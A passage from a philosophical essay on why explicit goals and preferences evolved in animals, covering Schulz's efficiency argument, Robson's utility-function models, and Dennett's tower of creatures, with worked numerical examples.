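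In *The benefits of rule following*, Schulz (2013) likewise finds Sterelny unclear about the relative benefits of drives and desires, and looks for an answer in the efficiency of decision-making.

### How old is goal-directed choice?

The psychologist Michael Tomasello proposes a much earlier start than Sterelny does. In *The Evolution of Agency* (2022), he describes four stages, using living animals as models for extinct ones. Early vertebrates, represented by lizards, pursued goals and could decide whether to act. Early mammals, represented by squirrels, could also imagine several possible actions and choose between them. Ancient apes understood something of why events happen and why others act as they do. Early humans formed goals together and held each other to shared standards. Tomasello thinks each stage was a response to a new kind of unpredictability in the animals' lives.

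Much of the disagreement about dates comes from the fact that these authors are dating different abilities.

| Author | Ability | Animals that have it |
|---|---|---|
| Christensen | Decoupled representation, as Sterelny defines it | Multicellular animals generally |
| Spurrett | Values attached to actions | Many animals, including some insects, crustaceans and cephalopods |
| Tomasello | Pursuing goals | Vertebrates, from lizard-like ancestors onward |
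| Tomasello | Imagining and choosing between actions | Mammals |
| Papineau | Learning new wants | Many birds and mammals |
| Sterelny | Preferences about the outside world | Hominids, perhaps some other species |
| Papineau | Explicit causal information | Uncertain, perhaps only hominids |

Spurrett bases his early date on learning from reward, which he treats as a sign that an animal attaches values to actions. Researchers have found such learning in bees, crabs and many other invertebrates. He describes nematode worms as apparently incapable of it, but dopamine helps to regulate their movement. Since dopamine or related chemicals are involved in reward in many other animals, he suspects that systems for valuing actions developed from systems for controlling the body.

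Tomasello and Papineau disagree about when means-end reasoning evolved, as well as how to define it. Tomasello places its origin in the first mammals, which lived over 200 million years ago, while Papineau places it in the hominid lineage, which is only about seven million years old. If mammals in general can imagine what different actions would lead to and choose on that basis, then at least some of their causal information is not confined to dispositions to behave in particular ways. Dickinson's findings on rats are consistent with Tomasello's date, but Papineau can explain them without assuming that rats imagine the results of their actions. Even if squirrels plan, they may have inherited the ability from the first mammals or evolved it long afterwards.

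## Schulz's proposal: goals replace a long list of responses

Papineau and Sterelny both look for something a simpler animal can't do, such as working out that it should shake a tree to get apples to throw, or pursuing a goal as complicated as social status. The philosopher Armin Schulz, in *Efficient Cognition* (2018), argues that representing facts and goals can be worthwhile even if it makes no new action possible, because it lets an animal do the same things with less machinery. Garson (2019), in *Review of Efficient cognition*, calls this a novel answer to a question philosophers have neglected.

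Schulz contrasts two ways of deciding what to do. In some ants, the smell of oleic acid, which dead ants give off, is enough to trigger cleaning. A person who gets a job offer combines the news with other information, such as the pay and what the new city is like, before deciding. Schulz calls the ant's method reflexive and the person's representational. He counts habits and conditioned behaviour as reflexive, along with inborn reflexes.

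Schulz accepts in *The Evolution of Representational Decision Making* that the person's method tends to be slower and to take more attention and concentration. He thinks it can make up for this by removing redundancy. Many perceptions call for the same response, and many responses follow a pattern. Belief-like states deal with the first kind of redundancy, and desire-like states, which he calls conative, deal with the second.

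### Grouping perceptions

In an essay from the same year, Schulz (2018) imagines an organism that has to avoid oncoming bicycles. A reflexive organism would have to link moving aside to the sight of a red bicycle, the sight of a blue one, the sound of a bell and the smell of rubber, and then do the same for scooters and mopeds. An organism with a single inner state for "large object approaching fast" could link moving aside to that one state.

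This example makes the saving look larger than it is, because the animal still has to connect those sights, sounds and smells to the inner state. If ten perceptions call for one response, an animal needs ten links to respond directly and eleven to respond through an inner state. Grouping starts to reduce the number of links when the animal has to combine perceptions, or when one group leads to several responses.

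A better example is an ape deciding whether to accept an offer to join a coalition, which Schulz describes in reply to a question from the philosopher Shannon Spaulding. A reflexive ape has to treat an offer made with a gesture separately from the same offer made with a look, and to treat offers from different coalitions separately too. With five kinds of coalition worth joining and four ways to make an offer, it needs 20 separate responses. A non-reflexive ape forms one state for "attractive coalition" and one for "offer", and joins when both are active.

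| | Reflexive ape | Ape that groups its perceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Connections at the start | 5 × 4 = 20 | 5 + 4 + 1 = 10 |
| Apes begin to use a new signal for offers | 5 new connections | 1 new connection |
| Joining becomes a bad idea | 20 changes | 1 change |

Grouping may also have benefits that don't depend on redundancy. Bill Skaggs, commenting on the proposal, points to the daily rhythms found in nearly all plants and animals. Light is a poor guide to the time of day when something blocks it, and the chemicals that keep an organism's internal time are more dependable. Skaggs suggests that the most primitive representations made up for missing information instead of simplifying responses. Schulz replies that an organism that uses light to form an inner state for "day" fits his account, but one that only reacts to an internal clock is reflexive, because he counts detecting one's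 own internal states as perception. This settles how to classify the rhythms, but Skaggs could still be right about their advantage, because an inner state that outlasts the cue is useful even with only one cue and one response.

### Computing the response

An animal uses conative representation, the half of the account that concerns goals, when it chooses its response by consulting an explicitly encoded rule for behaviour. In *Foundations of the Investigation of the Evolution of Representational Decision Making*, Schulz adds that an animal can do this without belief-like states, because the rule can apply directly to what it perceives. An animal can also have belief-like states that trigger its responses without any such rule.

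Suppose an animal digs for roots. The best digging time in minutes is its hunger multiplied by the food value of the roots, each rated from 1 to 4.

| | Food value 1 | Food value 2 | Food value 3 | Food value 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Hunger 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Hunger 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| Hunger 4 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |

A reflexive animal needs a response for each of the 16 combinations. Grouping the combinations that call for the same response would help a little, since the table contains only nine different digging times. But an animal that can multiply needs just one rule:

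minutes of digging = hunger × food value

If the best time also depends on danger, which has four levels, the table grows to 64 entries, and another four-level factor increases it to 256. Each new factor adds only one term to the rule.

Now suppose that the ground freezes and it becomes worth digging for only half as long. All 16 entries in the table are now wrong, and an animal that learns each response separately has to meet all 16 combinations again. The rule needs one new number:

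minutes of digging = ½ × hunger × food value

An animal with the rule could in principle learn that number from a single combination and apply it to the other 15.

Other changes favour the rule less. If a rival starts to guard the best roots, so that only a starving animal should go near them, three entries change (food value 4 with hunger 1, 2 or 3), and the rule needs an exception. With enough exceptions, the rule would be as long as the table. If the 16 best responses had followed no pattern, there would have been no short rule. This is why the book's chapter *The Evolution of Conative Representational Decision Making* traces the benefits of conative representation to patterns in how an organism reacts, and those of belief-like states to patterns in the world it reacts to. An animal's surroundings could therefore favour conative representation without belief-like states, or the reverse.

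Changing a rule is also riskier than changing one entry in a table. If six minutes of digging turns out to be too long, the ground may have frozen, or the animal may have come across one bad patch. If it changes its rule because of one bad patch, it will dig for the wrong time everywhere, whereas the same mistake in a table would spoil only one of its 16 entries.

### When the saving exceeds the cost

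Schulz expects representation to be adaptive when good behaviour depends on more than a few perceptions, when the animal can compute its response fairly easily, and when its surroundings change fairly often. His main example is again the ape choosing which coalition to join. The right choice depends on a large and complex set of perceptions, and it changes whenever the group does. But the ape can take its time, and it may need to consider only a few things, such as the size of the coalition and its own rank.

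A numerical version of the digging example shows how these conditions work together. Suppose that relearning one entry in the table, or one number in the rule, takes 2 units of energy, and that each use of the rule takes 0.1 units more than a reflex. When the ground freezes, the reflexive animal uses 16 × 2 = 32 units on relearning and the animal with the rule uses 2, which is 30 less. If the animals dig 200 times before the next such change, using the rule takes an extra 20 units, so the rule is better. If they dig 500 times, it takes an extra 50, and the table is better.

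The rule has a greater advantage when more perceptions are relevant, because the table gets longer. Easier computation also favours the rule by reducing the 0.1 that the animal loses on each dig, and more frequent change favours it by leaving fewer digs between changes. Harmful mistakes favour it because they make relearning each entry more harmful, and varied goals favour it because a reflexive animal needs a table for each goal. The rule can be better even if neither animal ever meets a new option.

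### Drayson's objections

We could do that calculation only because we measured everything in the same units. In her review of the book, the philosopher Zoe Drayson (2018) objects that it has no such measure and doesn't draw on the psychologists who have tried to define one. Some subtract effort from performance, and others divide performance by effort. Suppose a reflexive animal gains 6 units of food for 2 units of effort, while a representational one gains 10 for 4. The representational animal is more efficient if we subtract (6 against 4), but the reflexive animal is more efficient if we divide (3 against 2.5).

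Subtraction seems the better choice for an evolutionary argument, because an animal can use only what is left over to survive and breed. Spurrett, whose own argument for preferences rests on efficiency, defines efficiency in a way closer to division, as the degree to which an animal satisfies its goals relative to the resources it uses. He applies this definition to animals with similar goals and capacities, for which the two measures will disagree less often. Either measure would still require finding out what resources a reflex and a computation use, and the two processes are very different.

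Drayson also thinks that the comparison misdescribes reflexes. Schulz describes a reflexive organism as having 16 dispositions "to store and consider", which representation can cut to eight. But an ant doesn't look through a list of dispositions to find the right one. The table is our description of the ant, which has a set of mechanisms, each ready to respond to its own trigger. Sixteen such mechanisms need not be slower to use than eight. Drayson adds that it isn't clear why an organism would need concentration or attention to change a reflex. She traces the problem to Schulz's habit of speaking of "decision making" even in slime moulds and bacteria, although he says that readers who dislike this can speak of processes that determine behaviour.

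The objection refutes the claim that a long table takes more thought, but not the argument about changing surroundings. If an animal learns each response separately, it needs separate experiences to correct each one, whether or not it pays attention. In the frozen field, those experiences are hours of digging for too long. The argument is weaker for inborn reflexes, which selection has to change over generations, because one genetic change might well alter many of them at once.

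Schulz also expects a streamlined mind to have a streamlined brain, which matters because brains use a lot of energy. His evidence is that the brain removes unnecessary connections between nerve cells in early childhood and puberty, as people become more sophisticated thinkers. Drayson replies that fewer connections make a brain more efficient only if the energy they save outweighs any loss of performance or speed. The developmental studies show that the two kinds of streamlining occur together, not that one causes the other. How much the saved energy helps also depends on the environment. An animal could use it to grow a larger body, for example, but a larger body is an advantage only where there is enough food to maintain it.

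Another weakness of the pruning evidence is that pruning takes place within one growing brain, whereas Schulz's proposal compares two kinds of animal. An animal also needs extra brain tissue to hold and apply a rule. A better test would compare related species that have similar bodies and diets but differ in how they choose what to do.

An animal can also manage with something simpler than a table or a rule. Drayson notes that a female cricket finds a chirping mate without calculating where he is, because her hearing organs are placed so that the sound steers her. Researchers in embodied cognitive science use such cases to argue that bodies can do some of what others attribute to representations. If the cricket needs neither 16 responses nor a formula, showing that a formula is better than 16 responses doesn't explain why any animal would have a formula.

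Schulz, in *Applications of the Account of the Evolution of Representational Decision Making*, responds to a related argument that selection should favour animals that avoid the demands of representation by relying on their surroundings. He says this leaves out the benefits of representation, and that surroundings can also make representation less demanding. For example, an animal can store the intermediate steps of a calculation outside its head, or several animals can each solve part of a problem and share the results. Drayson thinks this reply overlooks the cricket, whose body replaces a calculation instead of assisting one. But the cricket's solution depends on its task staying the same, so it is a weaker objection to the proposal when an animal's tasks keep changing.

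Drayson points out that natural selection can favour a trait only if it is heritable and improves fitness, and the book doesn't discuss whether representational decision making is heritable. It is also hard to find evidence of what a general-purpose ability evolved for when no particular behaviour is distinctive of it. Schulz aims only to offer considerations that favour one hypothesis over another, not to prove one.

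The digging example suggests one way to get such evidence. An experimenter could train an animal on all 16 combinations, then halve the best digging time for every combination but let the animal experience the change in only one. An animal with 16 separate responses would keep digging too long in the other 15, while an animal with a rule could adjust its digging time in all of them.

### A rule is less than a goal

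The animal could adjust all its digging times without consulting anything. A signal for hunger could amplify a signal for food value, and the result could set how long the animal digs. This circuit would be as compact as the rule, and changing one connection would halve every digging time. Spurrett notes that a learning program's policy, which relates its situations to its actions, can be a table or a function, and he compares both to the stimulus-response associations of older psychology. Efficiency therefore favours compact control of behaviour, but that control could still be only a disposition to dig.

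The digging rule also doesn't represent an outcome. It relates hunger and food value to minutes of digging, but doesn't represent digging as a way to get roots. An animal could follow the rule perfectly without being able to work out that a stick would also get the roots.

The efficiency argument can also support means-end reasoning, although it needs a different example. Schulz lists some spatial environments among those that favour representation. Suppose an animal lives among 20 places joined by 30 paths and may want to get from any place to any other. A table of responses needs an entry for each pair of start and destination, or 20 × 19 = 380 entries. An animal that represents its destination, and separately stores where each path leads, needs only the 30 facts about paths and a way to combine them. If a flood blocks one path, the animal has to change only one fact, while the table may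 have dozens of wrong entries. A simple circuit can't easily replace this animal's reasoning, because the right path from each place depends on where the animal wants to go.

An animal's rules can then be more or less general. Some psychologists think that organisms use many specialised rules, and others that they use a few very general ones, such as choosing whatever has the highest expected value. Schulz treats this as a larger-scale version of the choice between reflexes and representation. For example, an animal could work out each time whether helping a companion serves its own interests, or it could skip the calculation by having a separate rule for helping. A genuine concern for others might therefore evolve partly because it is easier to apply than a calculation of self-interest.

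### Does representation make new decisions possible?

Spaulding accepts that an animal could make some decisions either reflexively or by representing its options, with efficiency the only real difference. But she suggests that other decisions come about only because an organism can represent its options. Schulz agrees that some decisions are hard to make reflexively, and gives the example of an organism that represents event A as the cause of both B and C. If it wants B, it may immediately try to bring about A rather than C, without having to learn this by association.

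For example, shaking a branch makes fruit fall and leaves rustle. An animal that has only learned that rustling goes with fruit might rustle leaves on the ground to get fruit, while one that represents the shaking as the cause of both would shake the branch.

Schulz nevertheless thinks that a sophisticated reflexive organism could imitate this choice well if it quickly learned that acting on A works better than acting on C. He therefore doesn't want to explain the benefits of representation solely by new decisions, though he allows that new decisions may be a benefit alongside efficiency.

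His reply works for the fruit, because an animal loses little by rustling a few leaves first. But however fast the reflexive animal learns, it has to try something before it can learn from the result, and the apple-tree primate may not survive a failed first attempt. The two animals therefore behave differently when the first attempt matters most, so efficiency can't be the whole difference between them.

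Even the weaker claim, that efficiency can be enough, would be important, because it would mean that explicit goals could evolve in an animal with exactly the same options as its ancestors. The animal with 30 paths might travel all 380 routes many times in its life and still be better off with a map than a table. As a by-product of this more efficient way to find familiar routes, it could also work out a new route the first time it wanted to go from one particular place to another.

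The proposal would also help explain how means-end reasoning could have evolved in steps, because it allows belief-like and conative states to be useful without each other. An ape that groups its perceptions benefits even if the grouped state leads directly to joining, and a digger with a rule benefits even if the rule applies directly to its hunger and the roots it smells. Neither animal reasons about means and ends, but each has part of what that reasoning requires.

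Evidence that could separate efficiency from novelty will be hard to find among apes in changing social groups. Schulz acknowledges that his account favours the same environments as Sterelny's and Millikan's, for different reasons. Species in which only one of the two could favour explicit goals would be more useful. For example, a fish might eat the same ten foods as its ancestors, in the same ways, while the value of each food shifts from month to month in a regular pattern. Efficiency could favour explicit rules or goals in this fish, but novel options could not. Another animal might live in stable surroundings and only occasionally meet an option none of its ancestors had, but its survival would depend on choosing well when it did. It would have little to relearn and would seldom use a rule, so any advantage of explicit goals would have to come from those few new choices.

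## Robson's model: preferences for choices evolution never met

Schulz's proposal can work for an animal that never meets a new option, whereas the economist Arthur Robson's is about new options. In *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (2001), Robson asks why natural selection would give an animal a measure of how good outcomes are when it could build in the right behaviour directly. Economists call such a measure a utility function, and it assigns higher numbers to better outcomes.

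Robson argues that built-in behaviour fails when the options change, whereas an animal with the right utility function can quickly learn which of two unfamiliar options is better. Economists say such an animal has preferences, but they mean only that it ranks outcomes, which is less than Sterelny requires of preferences.

### Two options with unknown results

Robson's model is a two-armed bandit, a problem that takes its name from the slot machine. An individual chooses between two options, or arms, over and over. Each choice brings some amount of food, but the individual doesn't know how likely each amount is. The amount of food affects how many offspring the individual can expect to have, which we can write as ψ(food). The better arm is the one with the higher value of:

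expected offspring = sum, over the possible amounts of food, of (probability of the amount × ψ(amount))

Suppose ψ is 0 for no berries, 3 for four berries and 4 for ten. One arm always gives four berries, and the other gives ten or none with equal probability. The risky arm gives more berries on average (5 versus 4) but fewer expected offspring (2 versus 3). An animal that compared only average amounts of food would choose the wrong arm.

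The successful type in the model has ψ built in as its utility function and follows a simple rule, which Vromen describes in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*. The individual alternates between the arms, keeping a running total of the difference in utility, and sticks to the arm that is ahead once the total passes a set level. The individual needs no beliefs about probabilities. Robson assumes a large number of choices, so the trial period can be long enough to make a mistake unlikely and still take up little of the individual's time.

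This type competes with one whose genes determine which arm it chooses. The second type does well only while the arm that was best for its ancestors is still the best.

Robson proves that a utility function based on ψ, together with the simple rule, leads to the best possible result however the two arms behave. He also proves the converse, that any individual that achieves this result with every pair of arms must act as if it had that utility function. For example, suppose one arm always gives four berries and the other gives ten with probability p and otherwise none. The expected numbers of offspring are 3 and 4p, so the best choice changes when p passes 3/4. An individual that always settles on the better arm must switch at that point, which shows that it values four berries three quarters as much as ten.

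The converse applies only to individuals that succeed with every pair of arms, so it is less demanding than it sounds. If one arm always gave more food than the other, an animal could succeed by comparing amounts.

Vromen objects that keeping a running total requires a good memory, which Robson assumes without explaining. He thinks a more plausible rule for our distant ancestors would be to stay with an arm if the last result was satisfying and otherwise to switch. If one arm satisfies the animal 80% of the time and the other 50%, an animal that follows Vromen's rule eventually spends about 71% of its time on the better arm and is satisfied about 71% of the time, whereas one that settles on the better arm is satisfied 80% of the time. The better memory therefore helps, but an animal without it still gets about 90% as many satisfying results.

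Animals with small brains can also do better than Vromen's objection suggests. *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* (Robson, 2001) cites an experiment in which great tits chose between two sources of reward with unknown chances of success. The birds gave up some immediate reward to learn more about the options, and came within 5% of the highest possible payoff. It is harder to answer Vromen's other complaint, that Robson compares a type that has a utility function with a type that doesn't, but offers no evidence that our ancestors ever competed with such simple rivals.

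### What selection fixes and what the individual learns

In Robson's model, selection fixes how much each outcome is worth, and the individual learns which options lead to it. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, compare selection to the owner of a firm who knows less than the manager about the daily business and so gives the manager an incentive to make profits. Selection has no intentions, but the comparison is useful because selection and individual learning draw on different experience. Selection over many generations can shape how much an animal values a balanced diet, but the best place to find nuts may change every year, too fast for selection to follow.

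Robson and Robalino's example is an animal that divides its time between foods and chooses where to look for each. For each food, it should go to the place with the highest chance of success. How it should divide its time depends on those chances and on how the foods contribute to its fitness. To make this concrete, suppose that:

fitness = √(amount of fruit) + √(amount of nuts)

If the best places give fruit on 60% of attempts and nuts on 20%, the animal should spend three quarters of its time on fruit. If the chances are reversed the next year, it should spend three quarters of its time on nuts. An animal that inherited the old division of time would have about 13% lower fitness in the second year. An animal that inherited the formula as its utility function and learned the local chances could choose the best division in both years.

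Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, argue that valuing food directly makes use of a long evolutionary history in which food was beneficial. An animal that valued only offspring would have to learn which foods increase their number, and an individual has too few offspring to learn this reliably.

Robson and Robalino show this with two options. Option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3, and option B reverses these probabilities. An individual that tries each option once, and then commits to whichever produced more offspring, commits to B a third of the time. It can then expect about 1.56 offspring (14/9), compared with about 1.67 (5/3) for an individual with a built-in preference for A. If that difference persisted, a lineage with the built-in preference would be about twice as large as the other after ten generations.

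Robson compares this to Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov. The program couldn't follow every line of play to the end of the game, so it looked a few moves ahead and scored the resulting positions by how much they would help it win. Food contributes to an animal's reproductive success much as a strong position contributes to winning at chess.

### Twenty values or 190 choices

Robson also has a counting argument, which doesn't involve chance. Suppose an animal may have to choose between any two of 20 foods. Selection could build in the right choice for each of the 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs. Or it could fix a value for each food, and the animal could choose whichever food had the higher value. This requires only 20 values, which are also enough for choosing from any of the 1,140 possible sets of three foods.

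| Foods | Values to fix | Possible pairs | Possible sets of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 45 | 120 |
| 20 | 20 | 190 | 1,140 |
| 40 | 40 | 780 | 9,880 |
| 100 | 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 |

The gap widens with every new food. A 21st food requires one more value, but it adds 20 pairs and 190 sets of three.

The disadvantage of values is that the animal also needs some way to compare them. Robson writes the cost of a list as dN(N − 1)/2, where N is the number of foods and d is the cost of specifying one choice. The cost of using values is C + cN, where c is the cost of specifying one value and C is the cost of being able to compare values. If c and d are both 1 and C is 50, the list has the lower cost for up to 11 foods, and values have the lower cost for 12 or more.

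This saving is like the one Schulz found in replacing a table of responses with a rule. But values also help with choices that have never come up. If the 20 foods were ranked from best to worst, and ancestors only ever had to choose between neighbours in the ranking, they would have faced 19 pairs. A list of the right choices for those pairs would not help with the other 171, but any set of values that gives the right choice for all 19 also gives it for the rest.

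This works because the foods have a consistent order. If apples are better than berries and berries are better than cherries, then apples are better than cherries. If the best choice depended on what else was available, the animal would need more than one value for each food.

The order alone is not enough for uncertain options like the arms of the bandit. The animal has to weigh a large gain against a small chance of getting it, so it needs values with the right distances between them. But a list would be even less useful, because probabilities can vary continuously, which makes the number of possible gambles unlimited.

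### Learning what others want

Other individuals also create new situations. In *The Evolution of Strategic Sophistication* (Robalino and Robson, 2016), players who learn each other's preferences compete with players who learn each game separately.

In the simplest version, one player chooses left or right, and a second player then chooses between the two outcomes on that side. Suppose the outcomes on the left are worth 10 and 1 to the first player, and the outcomes on the right are worth 6 and 4. Left is better if the second player would choose the 10 there, and right is better if the second player would choose the 1, so the first player can't tell which side is better from their own payoffs alone.

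A game learner treats every new combination of outcomes as a new problem and uses only its own payoffs to make its first choice. A preference learner watches what the second player chooses and remembers which outcome of each pair that player prefers. It can then use this knowledge in a game it has never seen.

New outcomes keep arriving. When there are K outcomes, the players play about K^α games before the next one arrives, so a higher α means slower novelty. Robalino and Robson prove that if each player has A actions to choose from, preference learners who make the best use of what they learn will eventually take over whenever:

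1 < α < A² − 1

With two actions, α must therefore be between 1 and 3. This is because each game has four places for an outcome, so a 21st outcome creates 21⁴ − 20⁴ = 34,481 new games but only 20 new pairs for a preference learner to learn about.

| α | Games before the 22nd outcome | What happens in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | Neither type can keep up |
| 2 | 441 | Preference learners take over |
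| 3.5 | About 42,400 | Game learners have already seen most of the games they play |

When novelty arrives too fast, the result depends on what each type does when it doesn't know what to expect. Game learners may do just as well as preference learners when novelty arrives too slowly, because they can remember what worked. If learning preferences also carries a fitness penalty, game learners could win in either case. At intermediate rates of novelty, preference learners still win if the penalty is small enough.

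The limits describe what happens as the number of outcomes grows without end, which it never does in a real population. Robalino and Robson suggest that a similar pattern would appear if an old outcome disappeared whenever a new one arrived, though the results would be less tidy.

Their result makes the condition that options be novel more precise. Novelty favours general information only if the situations are new but their parts recur often enough to learn about. The advantage of general information also grows with the number of moves. In a game with three players and two actions each, the player who moves first needs α to be above 7 to learn the games one by one, but only above 1 to learn the other players' preferences.

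Kimbrough, Robalino and Robson (2014), in *The Evolution of “Theory of Mind”*, tested people in a simplified two-player version of the game. Participants became significantly better at predicting their opponents' preferences, but the study found no such evidence that they learned complete games. This shows that people can use the method that wins in the model, but not that they evolved to do so because it wins.

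### Behaving as if it had a goal

Robson's mathematics describes what an animal chooses, so it can't establish what happens inside the animal. In their 2025 chapter, Robson and Robalino distinguish three meanings of utility. Representational utility is only a way to describe choices, and it applies to anything that chooses consistently. This is nearly the opposite of what philosophers mean by representation. Substantive utility is brain activity that drives choice, and hedonic utility is pleasure. Robson's proof that a successful individual must have a certain utility function concerns only representational utility.

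Robson and Robalino believe that animals have substantive utility too, and there is some evidence for it. Robson cites Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz's recordings from monkeys' brains. When a monkey could get one of two rewards, many cells in its orbitofrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead, responded more strongly to the signal for the one it preferred. But they responded less to the signal for that same reward when the alternative was even better. These cells seem to register how good a reward is compared with the alternative.

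An animal's brain can assign value to something without representing it as an explicit goal. The successful individual in the bandit model could be a model-free learner, like the hen that kept taking the path to spoiled wheat. Each meal changes the learner's running total, and the total determines which arm it chooses. It doesn't need to represent food as something to obtain, or to know that one arm leads to food. The model therefore explains why selection would set what counts as a reward, but not why an animal would reason about how to get it.

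Explicit representation would also require the animal to store what each option leads to separately from how good that outcome is, as the model-based hen did. The animal could then go straight to a place where it had seen nuts but never eaten any.

Robson and Robalino's foraging example comes close to this, because the animal combines the value of each food with its knowledge of where that food is. But they assume that the animal has this knowledge and can use it, so the example doesn't explain how either ability evolved.

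The competition between players provides a better argument for explicit representation. In the range where preference learners win, almost every game is new, so stored responses to particular games can't explain their success. They must keep information about other players' preferences from one game to the next and use it to choose different actions in different games. Explicit representation doesn't require consciousness, so this argument is compatible with Robalino and Robson's remark that both types of player could be "zombies", the philosophers' term for beings that behave like us but have no conscious experience.

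This argument applies only if the animal succeeds in new games. Robalino and Robson discuss vervet monkeys that give a leopard alarm when their group is losing a fight, which makes all the monkeys scatter. The caller may understand that the others want to avoid leopards, or it may once have given the alarm by accident during a fight and repeated it because it worked. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to see what the monkey does in a different situation where the same knowledge is useful.

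### Outcomes that have no value yet

So far, the options have been new, but the individual has known their value to it. In the bandit model, the individual may never have met a particular gamble, but Robson assumes that every amount of food the gamble can produce is familiar. Robalino and Robson introduce new outcomes, but each player knows what those outcomes are worth to it. They acknowledge that evolution couldn't prepare an animal for unrestricted novelty.

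Robson (2002), in *Evolution and Human Nature*, keeps the same division of labour, in which selection may fix preferences while beliefs depend on local knowledge. According to Vromen, Robson assumes there that selection must encode a new value for each new kind of consumption. One value is less to encode than a new choice for every pair of options, but encoding it could still take many generations. Until then, animals inherit no value for the new kind of consumption.

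Later models let utility change within a lifetime. Their starting point is that a brain can make only a limited number of distinctions. In an example from *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, an animal can tell only whether a reward is above or below some threshold. If two rewards are on the same side of it, the animal has to guess which is better. Where F is the proportion of rewards below the threshold:

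probability of a wrong choice = ½F² + ½(1 − F)²

The best threshold is the median, where F is ½ and the animal chooses wrongly 25% of the time. If rewards become scarcer, so that 90% fall below the old threshold, the error rate rises to 41% until the threshold moves.

Robson, Whitehead and Robalino (2022) propose a simple mechanism that adjusts utility to any distribution of rewards and eventually makes mistakes as rare as possible. It also produces the "hedonic treadmill", in which people get used to better circumstances and enjoy them less.

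This helps an animal when familiar kinds of reward become larger or smaller than they were for its ancestors. It doesn't give a value to a new kind of outcome, because the mechanism needs some signal of which rewards are better before it can adjust to them. A new fruit can get its value from its sweetness if selection has already made sweetness rewarding, but that value will be wrong if the fruit is also poisonous.

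Reasoning about consequences can correct that value in advance, which secondary reinforcement can't do. If an animal knows that fruit with a certain smell causes illness, and that illness is bad, it can give a low value to a new fruit with that smell before tasting it. Selection then needs to have fixed a value only for being ill, not for the fruit. The animal with the running total would have to eat the fruit to find out, and the first bite could kill it.

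## When a mistake can be fatal: planning by simulated prey

The ability to work out the consequences of an action before risking it appears on the third of four floors in the philosopher Daniel Dennett's tower of creatures. Darwinian creatures, on the ground floor, improve only over generations, because those that behave badly leave fewer offspring. Skinnerian creatures, on the second, also learn by trial and error during their own lives. Popperian creatures, on the third, first try out actions in thought and discard the bad ones. They are named after the philosopher of science Karl Popper, who said that this ability lets our theories "die in our stead". Gregorian creatures, at the top, use language and other social tools to benefit from what others have discovered.

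### What a model is worth

Suppose an animal has to cross a valley by one of ten routes. Only one is safe, and each time the animal takes a wrong one, it has a 20% chance of dying. If it survives, it turns back and tries another. A Skinnerian animal tries the routes in random order, so it is equally likely to make any number of mistakes from none to nine:

chance of survival = (1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8⁹) / 10 ≈ 45%

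A Popperian animal has a model of the valley that rules out eight of the wrong routes. Half the time it picks the safe route first. Otherwise it makes one mistake, which it has an 80% chance of surviving, so its overall chance of survival is (1 + 0.8) / 2 = 90%.

The benefit depends on how dangerous the mistakes are.

| Chance of death on a wrong route | Survival when trying all ten | Survival when choosing between two |
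|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 99.5% |
| 20% | 45% | 90% |
| 50% | 20% | 75% |
| 100% | 10% | 50% |

The model doesn't have to be very accurate. Trying two randomly chosen routes first would leave survival at 45%, so any model that does better than chance helps. Thinking can also be quite dangerous and still be worthwhile. With a 20% risk on each wrong route, the good model helps until the animal's chance of dying while it thinks reaches about 50%.

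An animal that has found the safe route no longer needs the model while that route stays safe. But if the safe route keeps changing and the animal has to search again five times in its life, its chance of surviving all five searches is about 2% by blind trial and 59% with the model.

### A tower that turns into a tree

Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, accepts the lower part of Dennett's tower but adds a floor to it. He calls animals Humean if they can learn that one event predicts another, as in Pavlovian conditioning. Even a nematode worm with 302 neurons can do this. In the survey of invertebrates he relies on, all the animals that learn by trial and error also seem to be Humean, but many Humean animals apparently can't learn by trial and error. So up to this point, each floor seems to rest on the one below.

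Above trial and error, he thinks, the tower splits into branches that can rejoin. Bees can learn an abstract relation such as "larger than" and apply it to new objects, and how they find their way home suggests a mental map, but they may have no rich notion of cause. Octopuses may be able to map and imitate but have little use for abstraction. Dennett put social learning near the top, but stingrays and red-footed tortoises can imitate, though neither is very social. An animal might reach the Popperian stage from several of these branches, so one advanced ability is little evidence that it has the others.

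Alex Taylor and his colleagues found an example of this in New Caledonian crows, which are skilled tool users. A person who sees the wind shake fruit from a branch may realise that they could shake the branch themselves. Taylor's team gave crows a similar opportunity with a puzzle box, where the birds could see an effect and then produce it by an action they had never tried. Unlike two-year-old children, the crows didn't do this, although they did repeat actions that had brought them food.

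Godfrey-Smith also thinks Dennett sometimes makes it too easy to count as Popperian, by including any animal that uses information from its surroundings to avoid acting blindly. Fish would then count. Godfrey-Smith objects that Pavlovian conditioning would be enough to meet this standard. He requires an animal to assess the consequences of an action internally before it acts. He is confident only that people can do this, though he thinks some mammals and birds might.

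The valley example shows why the stricter requirement matters. An animal with an inherited fear of narrow gorges might avoid the same eight routes as the Popperian animal and survive just as often. Danger favours any trait that keeps an animal away from bad options, even a simple fear. To explain why an animal would assess consequences, we need a danger that it couldn't survive by relying on a simple fear or a fixed route.

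### A chase on a grid

A moving predator might be such a danger. Mugan and MacIver (2020), in *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators*, simulated one on a 15-by-15 grid. A prey animal starts in the middle of one edge and has to reach a safe cell in the middle of the opposite edge, at least 14 moves away. The predator starts in a random place. It pursues the prey 75% of the time and otherwise moves at random, and on average it is one and a half times as fast as the prey.

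The planning prey has a complete map of the grid and an accurate model of how the predator behaves. When it loses sight of the predator, it keeps track of the places the predator could have reached. Before each move, it simulates its own possible moves and the predator's replies, using the same kind of search as AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go. It then makes the move that looks best, sees what happens and plans again. Mugan and MacIver varied how many future states the prey could simulate, up to 5,000 before each move.

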